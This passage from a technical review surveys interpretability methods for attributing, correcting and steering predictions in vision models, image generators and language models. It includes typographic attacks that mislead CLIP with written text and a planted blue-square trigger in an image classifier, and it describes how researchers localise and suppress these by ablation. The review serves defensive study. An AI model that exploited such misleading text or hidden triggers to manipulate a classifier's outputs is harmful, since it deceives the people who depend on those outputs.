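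The same experiments show that a simpler attribution can fail to match the effects of intervening. Direct logit attribution multiplies a feature's activation by how strongly its decoder direction favours "Yes" over "No", and leaves out the effects of later layers. When the 200 features that most favoured "No" by this measure were reset to their activations without the concept vector, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 per cent. Resetting the 200 features that most favoured "Yes" had no meaningful effect.

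Steering attribution also gave a high score to the feature that ranked first among those favouring "No". This is encouraging, but one feature isn't enough to show that the product predicts effects better than either gradient alone.

### Contributions instead of activations

SAEs usually learn from activations, so they find features that describe what a network represents, whether or not the output depends on it. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) introduces contribution decomposition (CODEC), which trains the SAE on attributions instead. CODEC is unrelated to contextual decomposition, despite the similar name.

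For example, a neuron with an activation of 4 and a gradient of −0.5 has an activation × gradient contribution of −2, so it counts against the prediction even though it is strongly active. Melander and colleagues found activation × gradient too noisy at a single point, so they mostly used integrated gradients with ten steps, taking the highest logit as the output.

The researchers applied CODEC to ResNet-50 and 50,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they summed the contributions of each channel (one pattern detector) over all positions to get one number per channel. The SAE then learned to rebuild these numbers from modes, groups of channels that tend to contribute together.

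At every layer analysed, fewer channels had large contributions than had large activations. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones, but this link weakened in later layers. The modes learned from contributions matched ImageNet classes better than those learned from activations, especially in the middle layers, although the SAE was not given the class labels.

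Melander and colleagues then used the modes to choose which channels to ablate. For the class "black widow", they took the two modes that best matched it and removed the channels with the highest weights in those modes, 2 per cent of the total. The network's accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while its accuracy on other classes hardly changed. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could accurately recognise only that class. Across randomly sampled classes, they could eliminate a class by removing fewer channels when they used modes based on contributions than when they used modes based on activations.

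This is good evidence that contributions are a better guide to ablation than activations, at least in this network. The comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage comes from grouping channels into modes, since ranking single channels by their contributions to a class might work nearly as well. Because it ablates whole groups, it also doesn't show whether a channel's contribution predicts the size of the effect of ablating that channel alone. Melander and colleagues call contributions a direct causal measure, but integrated gradients only estimates them, and the causal evidence comes from the ablations.

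On a vision transformer, contributions were again a better guide than activations, but ablation worked less well than in the convolutional networks. The researchers summed contributions over the transformer's tokens, treating them like positions in an image, and suggest that another way of combining tokens may work better. For large language models, they have tested only how the method's computation scales.

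## Can a single wrong prediction be corrected by changing the features behind it?

A single wrong prediction is often easy to correct, because many of a network's internal features push the output towards one class or another. It is harder to show that the change fixed the cause of the error, or that it left other predictions intact. Much of the research uses CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions and classifies a picture by finding the class name that fits it best. CLIP also recognizes written words, so a word written on an object can affect the prediction more than the object's appearance does.

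### Rescaling a suspect feature

Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, describe a four-step procedure built into a web tool called SemanticLens. The user runs the model on an image, and the tool ranks its SAE features by activation × gradient. For each feature, it shows a short description and the images that activate the feature most. The user forms a hypothesis about which feature caused the error, moves a slider m between −1 and 1, and reruns the prediction. The slider replaces the feature's activation a with

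a′ = a(1 + m)

Setting m to −1 turns the feature off, 0 leaves it unchanged and 1 doubles it. The output should change by roughly m times the feature's attribution, and rerunning the model shows the actual effect. Rescaling does nothing to an inactive feature, so the tool can't activate one that the model failed to detect.

One example uses WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions. The model misclassified a photograph of a melanoma when the word "regular" was written over it. The feature with the highest attribution for the wrong answer responds to text, and setting its slider to −1 restored the correct class. This is good evidence that the error on this photograph depended on that feature.

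The feature with the highest attribution isn't always the one to change. In an example where CLIP chooses between "nurse" and "doctor", a stethoscope feature has an attribution of 20.6 and a "woman" feature has 7.1. A stethoscope is reasonable evidence for a medical job, so the user suppresses "woman" instead. The scores don't measure whether evidence is legitimate. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and Berend, 2025), the work behind the tool's attributions, partly automated this judgement by checking whether a feature's meaning fits the class. It found hundreds of surprising features, including some for visible text and for quirks of the dataset.

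### Interviews with eight practitioners

Labarta and colleagues gave the tool to eight machine-learning researchers and engineers, only one of whom had used steering before. In one task, text in the picture misled CLIP. In the other, replacing a man with a woman shifted CLIP's job labels towards lower-status professions. Participants saw only the attributions at first, then got the sliders once they had begun to form hypotheses or had stopped making progress.

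| Task | Recognised the fault | Found the feature | Corrected the prediction | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading text | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 2.1 |
| Gender bias | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1.5 |

Three of the sixteen corrections came from participants who hadn't found the responsible feature. One corrected the text error on the fourth attempt without recognising that text was the problem. Another knew that text was the problem but corrected the predictions by amplifying features for bananas and cities.

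A correction of this kind that works on one image may not work on the next. Suppose two photographs of bananas have the word "zebra" written on them, and the banana is partly hidden in the second. The table gives made-up contributions to the score for "banana" minus the score for "zebra". This difference must be positive for the model to answer correctly.

| | Clear banana | Partly hidden banana |
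|---|---|---|
| Text feature | −3 | −3 |
| Shape feature | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Colour feature | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | −1 | −2 |
| Total with the text feature off | 2 | 1 |
| Total with the shape feature doubled | 0.5 | −1.5 |

Either change corrects the prediction for the clear banana, but only suppressing the text feature works for both.

Before they had the sliders, two participants said they strongly trusted the explanations because they found them plausible and coherent. With the sliders, six based their trust on how the predictions responded to their changes. That is a better reason, though it applies only to the images they tried. Three participants wanted further evidence, such as results on a full test set, and one of them considered the method too uncertain for medical uses where lives are at stake.

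When asked about risks, seven participants named at least one. Three worried that changing one feature would affect others, and two that too much steering would make the model worse overall. Three pointed out that correcting one prediction doesn't guarantee the correction will generalise. One suggested a global score to show how much each local correction harms performance elsewhere. Only one participant understood that the slider multiplies an activation; several thought it adjusted the model's weights.

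The interviews show that practitioners can correct obvious faults with this tool. Seven of the eight participants suppressed suspect features, while only two amplified features that supported the right answer. But without a control group, the study can't show that the attributions helped. A group with the same sliders in random order might have done as well, especially since one participant succeeded by trial and error.

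The sliders always came after the attributions, and the gender task after the text task, so practice could explain both the change in reasoning and the smaller number of attempts. The perfect success rate also makes it impossible to measure an improvement. Even if the eight were a random sample of practitioners, eight successes out of eight would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 63 per cent. Labarta and colleagues warn against expecting similar results on subtler faults.

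### Component attribution

An earlier method, COAR (component attribution via regression), scores parts of the network itself, such as convolution filters, so it doesn't need an SAE. To score the 22,720 filters of a ResNet-50 for one image, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, set the weights of a random 5 per cent of them to zero. They then recorded the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest other logit. After 100,000 such ablations, they fitted a linear regression:

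predicted margin = b + the sum of w over all filters still in place

Each filter's w estimates how much that filter adds to the margin. The method resembles LIME, with filters in place of input features. Its predictions for new random ablations had an average correlation of 0.65 with the actual margins. The best alternative, ablating each filter separately and adding up the effects, reached 0.34. Like occlusion, separate ablations can miss a filter's effect when another filter compensates for its removal.

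To correct an error, Shah and colleagues compare each filter's scores on the target images with its scores on a set of reference images. They ablate the filters that lower the margin most on the target images relative to the reference images. In one case, ablating three filters changed the prediction from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen". They corrected every misclassified image in ImageNet's validation set this way, using a separate edit for each, and the median loss of overall accuracy was at most 0.2 per cent.

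The validation set has 50,000 images, so that loss of 0.2 percentage points is a net loss of 100 correct predictions to correct one. The effects were also uneven. In the ballpoint-pen example, the images whose margins changed most, in either direction, had similar visual features, such as pen-like objects.

The trade-off is much better when many images share a fault. The next table shows edits that Shah and colleagues made using small sets of examples.

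| Aim of the edit | Components ablated | Accuracy on target images | Effect on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 | 66% to 20% | Overall accuracy preserved |
| Improve the worst group in Waterbirds (bird photographs) | 210 | 64% to 83% | Average accuracy preserved |
| Improve the worst group in CelebA (celebrity faces) | 26 | 47% to 85% | Test accuracy down 5% |
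| Ignore a planted blue square that triggers "airplane" | 25 | 37% to 84% | Change of at most 1% |
| Make CLIP ignore misleading text | 300 | 51% to 89% | Accuracy without added text preserved |

The CLIP edit used only 15 pairs of images, each pair showing an image with and without computer-added text. It also raised accuracy on real typographic attacks from 54 to 86 per cent, so it had captured more than the look of the artificial text.

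Shah and colleagues say that ablation is probably not the most effective way to edit a model. They also note that researchers disagree about whether locating a behaviour makes it easier to change. For example, Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact in a language model doesn't necessarily help with editing it.

### Features that activation rankings miss

Some components of an image generator suppress a concept. In *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024) used component attribution to identify these components by their negative scores, and proposed ablating them to make the concept more likely to appear.

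*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traces such influences from feature to feature in FLUX.1[schnell], a generator that turns random noise into a picture in four steps. The generator processes text and images in separate streams that exchange information through attention. *DifFRACT* replaces its feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a block's output from its input. For one prompt and one step, it then fixes the attention weights, the scaling in the normalisation layers and the set of active features. The remaining calculation is linear, so activation × gradient gives each earlier feature's exact contribution to a later feature in this frozen network.

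The result is an attribution graph, which traces one chosen feature back through the features that raise or lower it. Building a graph takes up to 1,000 backward passes, or about 40 minutes on one H100 chip. Mazur and colleagues then tested the graphs by multiplying activations by factors such as −15 or −80. To assess the effects, annotators labelled the resulting pictures without knowing which change had produced them.

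For the prompt "a baseball bat on a table", ranking features by their activation on the words "baseball bat" finds features for the object itself. The graph also contains context features, which respond to related words such as "batter" and "glove" but are inactive on "baseball bat". Suppressing the context features left an object with the right shape but no recognisable identity, such as a plain wooden stick, in 87.5 per cent of pictures. Suppressing the object's own features did so in 27.1 per cent and more often replaced or removed the object. The size of this difference depends on the labeller. When a vision-language model labelled the pictures using the same instructions, the figure for context features was only 37.5 per cent, because the model still recognised many of the sticks as bats.

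Another graph contained a feature that is active on the word "dog" and suppresses features for cats. Reversing this feature alone produced no cats in 36 pictures. Suppressing the dog features alone removed the dog in 29 pictures but produced only one cat. Changing both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1 per cent of pictures. The combined test also used weaker changes to the dog features, so it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the cat-suppressing feature.

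Graphs can also help when a prompt asks for an unusual colour. FLUX often draws "a white stop sign" in red because features for typically red objects activate its red feature. Mazur and colleagues suppressed the red feature and three others, which they chose in four different ways. Each row of the table covers 240 pictures.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
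| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature + the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Red feature + the three most active relative to a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Red feature + the three most often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature + three from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph's features did better on colour than features that are often active with the red feature, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their clearer advantage was in destroying fewer objects, but that 7.9-point gap came from one annotator's labels and shrank to 2.5 points with the vision-language model's labels. Of the 33 objects that the graph's features destroyed, 30 were blue strawberries. Mazur and colleagues suggest that colour is part of what makes a strawberry recognisable, so suppressing the strawberry's association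 with red also removes the fruit.

### Side effects and generalisation

Changing one feature is sometimes not enough to change a prediction. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) suppressed eight interpretable features, one at a time, in an aircraft classifier. No predictions changed, even on the images that activated the feature most. Blurring the matching part of the picture and its surroundings changed 22 per cent of predictions, compared with 4.5 per cent for a comparable random region. Sharma chose the features by hand, not by attribution, and the classifier was right 92.2 per cent of the time. Overturning a confident correct prediction is probably harder than correcting a narrow error.

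A feature can also represent more than its label suggests. Mazur and colleagues found two features for reflections in neighbouring layers of FLUX, and the graph identified the earlier one as the main source of the later one. When suppressing the later feature weakened or removed a reflection, the water or mirror stayed intact in only 37.5 per cent of cases, compared with 86.4 per cent for the earlier feature.

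Such side effects can be severe when a correction applies to every input. In *Reactive Model Correction* (2024), Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues studied skin-lesion classifiers that had learned to rely on plasters, pen marks and reflections. A standard correction finds the direction in the activations that represents each artefact, then sets the activation along that direction to its average for images without the artefact. In one network, this reduced accuracy on clean images from 85.3 to 51.5 per cent. The directions overlapped with useful information. For example, pale patches of skin also activated the direction for reflections.

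Bareeva and colleagues then applied the correction only when a detector found the artefact and the network predicted a class associated with it. Accuracy on clean images recovered to 84.4 per cent. On images with artificially added reflections, it rose from 57.9 per cent without correction to 63.0 per cent. But on images with naturally occurring artefacts, it fell from 83.9 to 58.9 per cent. These artefacts are correlated with the diagnosis in this dataset, so the network may have relied on them to classify some images correctly and misclassified those images once it ignored the artefacts.

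Overall accuracy can hide changes in the kinds of error a model makes. *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors* (2026) therefore ablates each feature and measures the effect on each type of error in radiology reports separately. In that study, the set of features whose removal reduced false findings differed from the set whose removal increased missed findings.

Corrections generalise better when researchers choose them using many images and check them on others. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) ranked CLIP's attention heads by how much of their attention went to text in pictures. Going down the list, they ablated each head whose removal improved accuracy on images with misleading text, stopping before ordinary accuracy fell by a full percentage point. Accuracy improved on every set of misleading images they tested, by up to 31 points. On ordinary images, it mostly stayed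 within one point of the original, and the largest loss was 1.74 points. The edited models are worse at reading text, so Hufe and colleagues recommend them only where the danger of manipulation outweighs the value of recognising text.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, find text-reading heads without class labels, partly by measuring how much each head's features depend on the parts of an image that contain text. They then redirect those heads' attention away from the image. Across five versions of CLIP, this improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9 per cent and reduced accuracy on ordinary images by at most about 1 per cent. An adaptive version intervenes only when a head's output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free images, which nearly eliminates the loss on ordinary images. This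 version may still suppress text that the user wants CLIP to read, because a useful label could trigger the same response as a misleading one.

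## Which internal features should be changed to steer a language model?

An engineer who wants a language model to write about hair can choose among tens of thousands of SAE features, usually by their labels, which summarise the text that activates each feature most. But a feature that is active when the model reads about something does not necessarily make the model write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) describes two features from Google's Gemma 2 models. The first responds strongly to the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, and amplifying it further made the model repeat "school", as if "primary" had just appeared. Amplifying the second, which is from a later layer, made the model continue "She saw" with a girl whose hair was a mess.

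The "primary" feature represents text the model has just processed, and later layers use it to predict what comes next. Its label is correct, but it is the wrong feature to change to make the model write "primary".

### Correlation, gradient and measured effect

Many researchers choose features by comparing their activations on text that shows the desired behaviour with their activations on text that doesn't, rather than by relying on labels. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) tested four scores for this comparison: the difference in average activation, the difference in how often the feature is active, a combination of both, and mutual information (how much a feature's activation reveals about the behaviour). Each method then builds a steering vector from the k highest-scoring features.

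These scores seem to be an imperfect measure of how well features steer a model. As the number of top-ranked features (k) increased from 100 to 1,500, success in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. Liu and colleagues also combined the top 50 features with 50 drawn at random from those ranked 51 to 150. Some of these combinations steered Gemma better than the top 100 did.

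One reason may be that SAEs often split a concept into several similar features. An SAE might have one feature for angry letters and another for angry conversation. If the examples contained only conversation, the feature for letters would get a low score. Liu and colleagues therefore start with high-scoring features and add those with the most similar decoder directions, giving less weight to the less similar ones. This raised the average success rate in all 24 combinations of model, task and score, but the mean gain was only 1.4 percentage points. The choice of score often mattered more. For sentiment in Llama, success rates ranged from 45 to 66 per cent across the four scores before any neighbours were added.

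All four scores are correlations, and Guo and colleagues proved that correlations generally don't determine a feature's effect on the output. Gradients provide more direct information about that effect. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ranks SAE features by activation × gradient, averaged over the prompt's tokens, so a weakly active feature can outrank a strongly active one.

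They tested both rankings on questions about short passages that Gemma 2 9B Instruct had answered correctly. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed exactly right after they set each ranking's top features to zero.

| Features set to zero | Ranked by activation | Ranked by activation × gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8 | 80.5 |
| 10 | 91.8 | 51.2 |
| 20 | 85.5 | 39.5 |
| Half the number active on the last token | 53.4 | 30.6 |

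The gradient ranking is clearly better at finding the features that the model needs. Its advantage was smaller for steering, perhaps because a feature can be necessary for an answer without being enough to produce a different one. Shu and colleagues replaced the top features for one question with those from another question about the same passage, and checked whether the model answered the second question instead. With ten features replaced, it did so 8.0 per cent of the time using the gradient ranking and 4.6 per cent using activations.

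Activation × gradient also gives every inactive feature a score of zero, so it can't find a feature for a concept that is absent from the prompt. The most direct alternative is to turn each feature up and measure the result, as Arad and colleagues do. Their method begins with the logit lens, which passes a feature's decoder direction straight to the model's output layer and lists the 20 tokens it favours most. Two scores use this list:

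- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature which also appear in the list.
- The output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes the highest-ranked token from the list after a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".

For the output score, they calculate

P = (1 − token's rank / vocabulary size) × token's probability

and subtract P without steering from P with steering. The rank hardly affects the result. In a vocabulary of 100,000, a token with a probability of 0.01 must be among the top 100, so the term in brackets is at least 0.999. In practice, the score is close to the rise in one token's probability. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The "hair" feature scores 0 and 0.81.

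Few features in Gemma 2 had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were highest in early layers, output scores were highest in late layers, and both were low in the middle layers. Even features with two high scores could steer the model oddly. For example, amplifying a feature whose top token was "contact" produced text full of the word "lenses".

Arad and colleagues then counted how many of a feature's 20 favoured tokens appeared in short steered texts. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per text for all features, but 1.1 to 1.4 when they kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. The filter also helped when they considered only later layers, so its benefit did not come only from favouring those layers. This test is partly circular because the filter and the measure of success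 use the same list of tokens.

Features in later layers can be harder to steer. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses the geometry of features to predict how easily they can be steered. In one 9-billion-parameter model, 46 per cent of the features at layer 36 didn't respond within the tested range of steering strengths, compared with 2.7 per cent at layer 20.

### Activations for detection, gradients for steering

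Comparisons of SAE features depend on which features the SAE happened to learn. Drechsel and Herbold (2026), in *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, avoid this by constructing one direction for each concept chosen in advance. In a sentence where the next word is "she", for example, they compare the model's internal quantities for "she" with those for "he". They used three signals:

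- activation values, measured once the word is in the text
- activation gradients, which show how the loss for the word changes as the activations before it change
- parameter gradients, which show how the same loss changes with the model's weights

They turned each signal into a direction in two ways. The first, a contrastive mean, averages the differences between the two words. The second trains a small encoder-decoder to compress the signal to a single number and predict the difference from it. They tested the resulting six methods on ten language models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. The 15 tasks included pronouns, emotions, facts about cities and repeated patterns.

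The detection score is the worst result from several checks of whether the direction distinguishes the concept from neutral text and from rival concepts. The intervention score is the average of how much the target word's probability rises when the model is steered towards the word and how much it falls when the model is steered away. The steering strength was limited so that a general measure of language modelling fell by no more than 1 per cent.

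Across the ten models, the contrastive mean of activation values was best at detection, and the contrastive mean of parameter gradients was best at intervention. Pretrained SAE features had the smallest average effect, at 5.0 percentage points. The next table shows the average scores for Qwen-3.5-2B on eight of the tasks, including scores for a linear probe tested as an extra comparison.

| Signal | Method | Detection, out of 100 | Change in target probability, points |
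|---|---|---|---|
| Activation values | Contrastive mean | 96 | 5.7 |
| Activation values | Encoder-decoder | 91 | 5.9 |
| Activation gradients | Contrastive mean | 87 | 16.8 |
| Activation gradients | Encoder-decoder | 90 | 13.1 |
| Parameter gradients | Contrastive mean | 93 | 17.4 |
| Parameter gradients | Encoder-decoder | 77 | 12.0 |
| Activation values | Linear probe | 99 | 0.9 |

The probe shows the contrast most clearly, with nearly perfect detection and almost no effect on the output.

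The definitions of the signals largely explain this pattern. A difference in activations shows how the model's internal state varies with the concept, whereas a gradient shows how changing that state would alter the output. Suppose the two entries of an activation vector are on average 4 and 1 higher when a concept is present, so the activation difference is (4, 1). If raising the first entry by 1 raises the target logit by 0.1, and raising the second by 1 raises it by 2, the gradient is (0.1, 2).

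| Direction | Distance between the two groups' averages | Rise in logit from a step of length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation difference | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Gradient | 1.2 | 2.0 |

For a small enough step, no direction raises the logit faster than the gradient, though real steering uses larger steps.

Timing may explain part of the gap. Activations for "he" and "she" differ only after the word appears, but steering has to act before the model predicts the word. Gradients are available at that earlier position. To test this, Drechsel and Herbold chose SAE features using activations from just before the word. This raised the average effect from 5.0 to 7.5 points, still far below that of the gradient methods. They couldn't run this test on their own activation-based directions because the earlier activations are identical for both words.

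Two features of the design favour gradients. The intervention score measures only the probability of the word whose loss was used to compute the gradient, not the text that follows. The researchers also chose the layers for the contrastive means by detection score, but always used all layers together for the encoder-decoders. Contrastive means of activation values steered better when applied to all layers at once than to the single best layer for detection, while those of activation gradients steered worse. When all layers were used, activation gradients lost most of their advantage over activation values. Parameter gradients remained the best for intervention.

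Engineers can also choose features separately for each prompt. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, train SAEs on the query vectors in attention heads. They average the SAE features over examples of each target behaviour, such as finding a short or a safe path through a maze. For a new prompt, they use a gradient to adjust the features step by step until they are closer to the desired behaviour's average than to the others. This gradient is based on resemblance to the examples, so it lacks the advantage Drechsel and Herbold found, of pointing directly towards a change in the output.

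### Are SAE features worth steering?

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest case against SAE steering. The benchmark uses 500 concepts, taken from the labels of existing SAE features, for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The supervised methods also get 144 synthetic examples per concept. A language model gives each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is 0 if any rating is 0.

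The table gives averages over both models and all layers. In the detection column, 0.5 is the result of guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
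| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains a single direction to detect the concept and steer towards it. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and even steering with the difference in average activations worked better than steering with the SAE.

The two SAE rows are the most relevant to choosing features. When Wu and colleagues replaced the feature labeled with the concept with the one that best detected it in the examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. They also tested gradient × input and integrated gradients for detection, which scored 0.246 and 0.426, both worse than guessing. They didn't test either method for steering, and Drechsel and Herbold's results suggest that gradients are more useful for steering than for detection.

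Wu and colleagues attribute the SAE's poor results partly to its feature labels. The automated process that produced them tends to describe single words and miss broader ideas, so some tests may have used a feature for a concept it never represented.

Arad and colleagues replied that the benchmark had used the wrong features. For Gemma-2-9B, they kept only features with output scores of at least 0.1.

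| SAE features | Steering, layer 20 | Steering, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Original AxBench result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The paper describes the filter as a two- to threefold improvement, but its unfiltered scores were already much higher than those from the original experiment. At layer 31, about three quarters of the increase came from repeating the experiment, possibly because different instructions were sampled or the rating model was unstable. The filter itself raised the score by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31.

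Removing a feature from this test also removes its concept, so the filtered average covers an easier set of concepts. The scores for LoRA and the other methods still cover all the concepts. The higher average doesn't help an engineer who needs one of the removed concepts.

The benefit of filtering by output score may also depend on the model. *From Input to Output* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether a feature will steer well, based on descriptions of what activates it and what it changes in the output. On 500 concepts at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, steering with this filter scored 23.2 per cent higher than steering with no filter and 30.5 per cent higher than filtering by output score, averaged over different numbers of retained features. These figures imply that filtering by output score was about 6 per cent worse than not filtering.

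Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published a more ambitious reply, *Steering LLMs?*, in May 2026. Its full title includes the claim that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) "can" outperform simple baselines. They matched SAE features to the tags on Stack Exchange posts instead of using existing labels. For example, a feature gets the label "baseball" if it is active in much of the text of posts tagged "baseball" and in few other posts. They rejected rare tags and features with low output scores, then kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

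Several forums produced features that steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, though prompting still worked better. Dropping the output score from the selection changed the results only modestly, so most of the gain came from carefully matching features to concepts.

This seems to contradict AxBench, where choosing features by detection didn't help. One likely reason is that AxBench required a feature for every concept on its list, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen could keep only the concepts that had a clear match. They also compared their features with LoRA's published score, which was measured on different concepts. Their concepts were probably easier, since prompting also did better on them. The results show that SAEs contain some features that steer well, but not that an SAE is likely to have one for whatever concept an engineer needs. Jørgensen and Hansen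 call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for deployed products.

### Effects that the label leaves out

Researchers often check a feature's label by steering the feature at one typical strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) show what this can miss. They vary the strength in both directions, steer several features together, and compare the results with those from random directions that distort the activations by a similar amount.

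Amplifying a feature can make the behaviour its label describes less common. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labelled "AI self-disclaimer", for statements such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". Without steering, 87.5 per cent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature reduced this to 34.4 per cent, and doubling the strength reduced it to zero. At the lower strength, the model instead described itself as deep in contemplation, although only 12 of the 96 answers were free of heavy repetition.

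In a cleaner example from Gemma-2-2B, suppressing a feature with a similar label reduced disclaimers from 97.2 to 61.1 per cent and raised the share of answers in which the model spoke as "we" from 5.6 to 100 per cent. Nearly nine in ten of these answers were free of heavy repetition. The label describes when the feature is active, but the switch to "we" could not have been predicted from it. It is unclear how often this happens, since a screen of the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen found no other coherent case.

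Testing one feature at a time can also miss the effect of changing several together. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied three Qwen features related to philosophy, disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and car-repair instructions intact. Suppressing all three sometimes kept a recipe's layout but filled it with meaningless codes, such as "Tomato Vc. 100+". This happened in 7 of 72 outputs. It happened in 6 of 2,400 outputs for random directions that caused a similar distortion, and in none of 360 for five other sets of three features.

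The study also found that standard detectors can miss repetitive steered text. These detectors look for very short outputs and repeated words, but in some settings they flagged no failures even though the variety of words had fallen to about a third of normal. An engineer who uses such a detector to choose a feature could mistake repetitive text for successful steering.

### Building the concepts into the model

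Choosing which features to change would be easier if their meanings and effects were known from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) introduced Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs that aims for this. It generates text by filling in masked tokens, a block at a time. Before training, the team built a library of over 33,000 concepts and an automatic annotator, which labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with them.

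Between the transformer and the output layer, Steerling has a concept module that represents each concept as a direction. The vector that reaches the output layer is a sum of known concepts, a part for information that the library doesn't cover, and a residual. Because the output layer is linear, each token's logit is also a sum:

logit = contributions of known concepts + contribution of the unknown part + residual

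As in the linear sentiment score, a concept's contribution equals its effect. If "football" contributes 1.2 to the logit for "goal", removing the concept at that point lowers the logit by exactly 1.2. Because the model was trained on masked text, masked tokens also provide a natural baseline for its input.

To measure how this design affects performance, Madsen and colleagues trained models of different sizes, with and without the concept module, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The module reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with scale. Larger models predicted concepts more accurately and relied more on them and less on the residual. In Steerling-8B, the module makes up 4 per cent of the parameters. That model's average benchmark performance was within about 10 per cent of that of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing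 power.

These figures show that the design is feasible, but they don't measure how well steering works. The exact sum covers only the last step of the computation. An ordinary transformer still computes how active each concept is, and a changed token affects everything the model writes afterwards. An engineer can calculate how doubling the "football" concept changes the next token's logits, but has to run the model to see how it affects the rest of the paragraph.

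## How can attributions to input tokens produce a steering vector?

A steering vector acts on a model's internal activations, so scores for words or image patches must be converted into a vector before they can be used for steering. *GrAInS* (Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) does this by masking the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how the activations change. The method, also called GrAInS, needs only pairs of better and worse answers to the same prompts, not an SAE or feature labels.

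### From token scores to a vector

GrAInS begins with a score for how strongly the model prefers one answer to another:

preference = log P(preferred answer) − log P(dispreferred answer)

Suppose a photograph shows an empty bench and the question is "Who is sitting on the bench?" If the model gives "No one" a probability of 0.02 and "A man" a probability of 0.08, its preference for "No one" over "A man" is log(0.02/0.08) = −1.39. Integrated gradients scores every entry of each token's vector against a neutral baseline, and GrAInS adds up a token's scores to get its attribution. An image patch showing the empty seat might get a positive attribution, while the word "Who" might get a negative one because it suggests that somebody is there.

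GrAInS then picks the k tokens with the highest positive attributions and the k with the most negative ones. It runs the model once with each set replaced by baseline values. At every layer, it compares the hidden state at the final token of the input with the state from the unmasked run:

δ⁺ = original state − state without the positive tokens

δ⁻ = original state − state without the negative tokens

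Fifty examples give 50 differences of each kind per layer. Averaging them could cancel differences that point in opposite directions, so Nguyen and colleagues take the first principal component, the direction that captures the most variation. It accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the variation in their data. The steering vector for a layer is the component for the positive tokens minus the component for the negative ones. A principal component has no sign of its own, since (1, 0) and (−1, 0) describe the same line, so anyone who reimplements this step has to choose a sign, and the wrong one would push the model towards the worse answers.

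When the model answers a new prompt, GrAInS multiplies this vector by a strength λ and adds it at every layer and every token position. It then rescales each activation vector to its original length. For example, an activation of (3, 4) has a length of 5. Adding (2, 0) gives (5, 4), which has a length of 6.40. Multiplying by 5/6.40 restores the length to 5 and gives about (3.90, 3.12), so the rescaling reduces the second entry from 4 to 3.12 even though the addition left it unchanged.

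Rescaling therefore limits the size of the activation but not the change in its direction. After a push of (20, 0), the rescaled activation would be (4.93, 0.86), which still has a length of 5 but has lost most of its original second entry.

### Results against other methods

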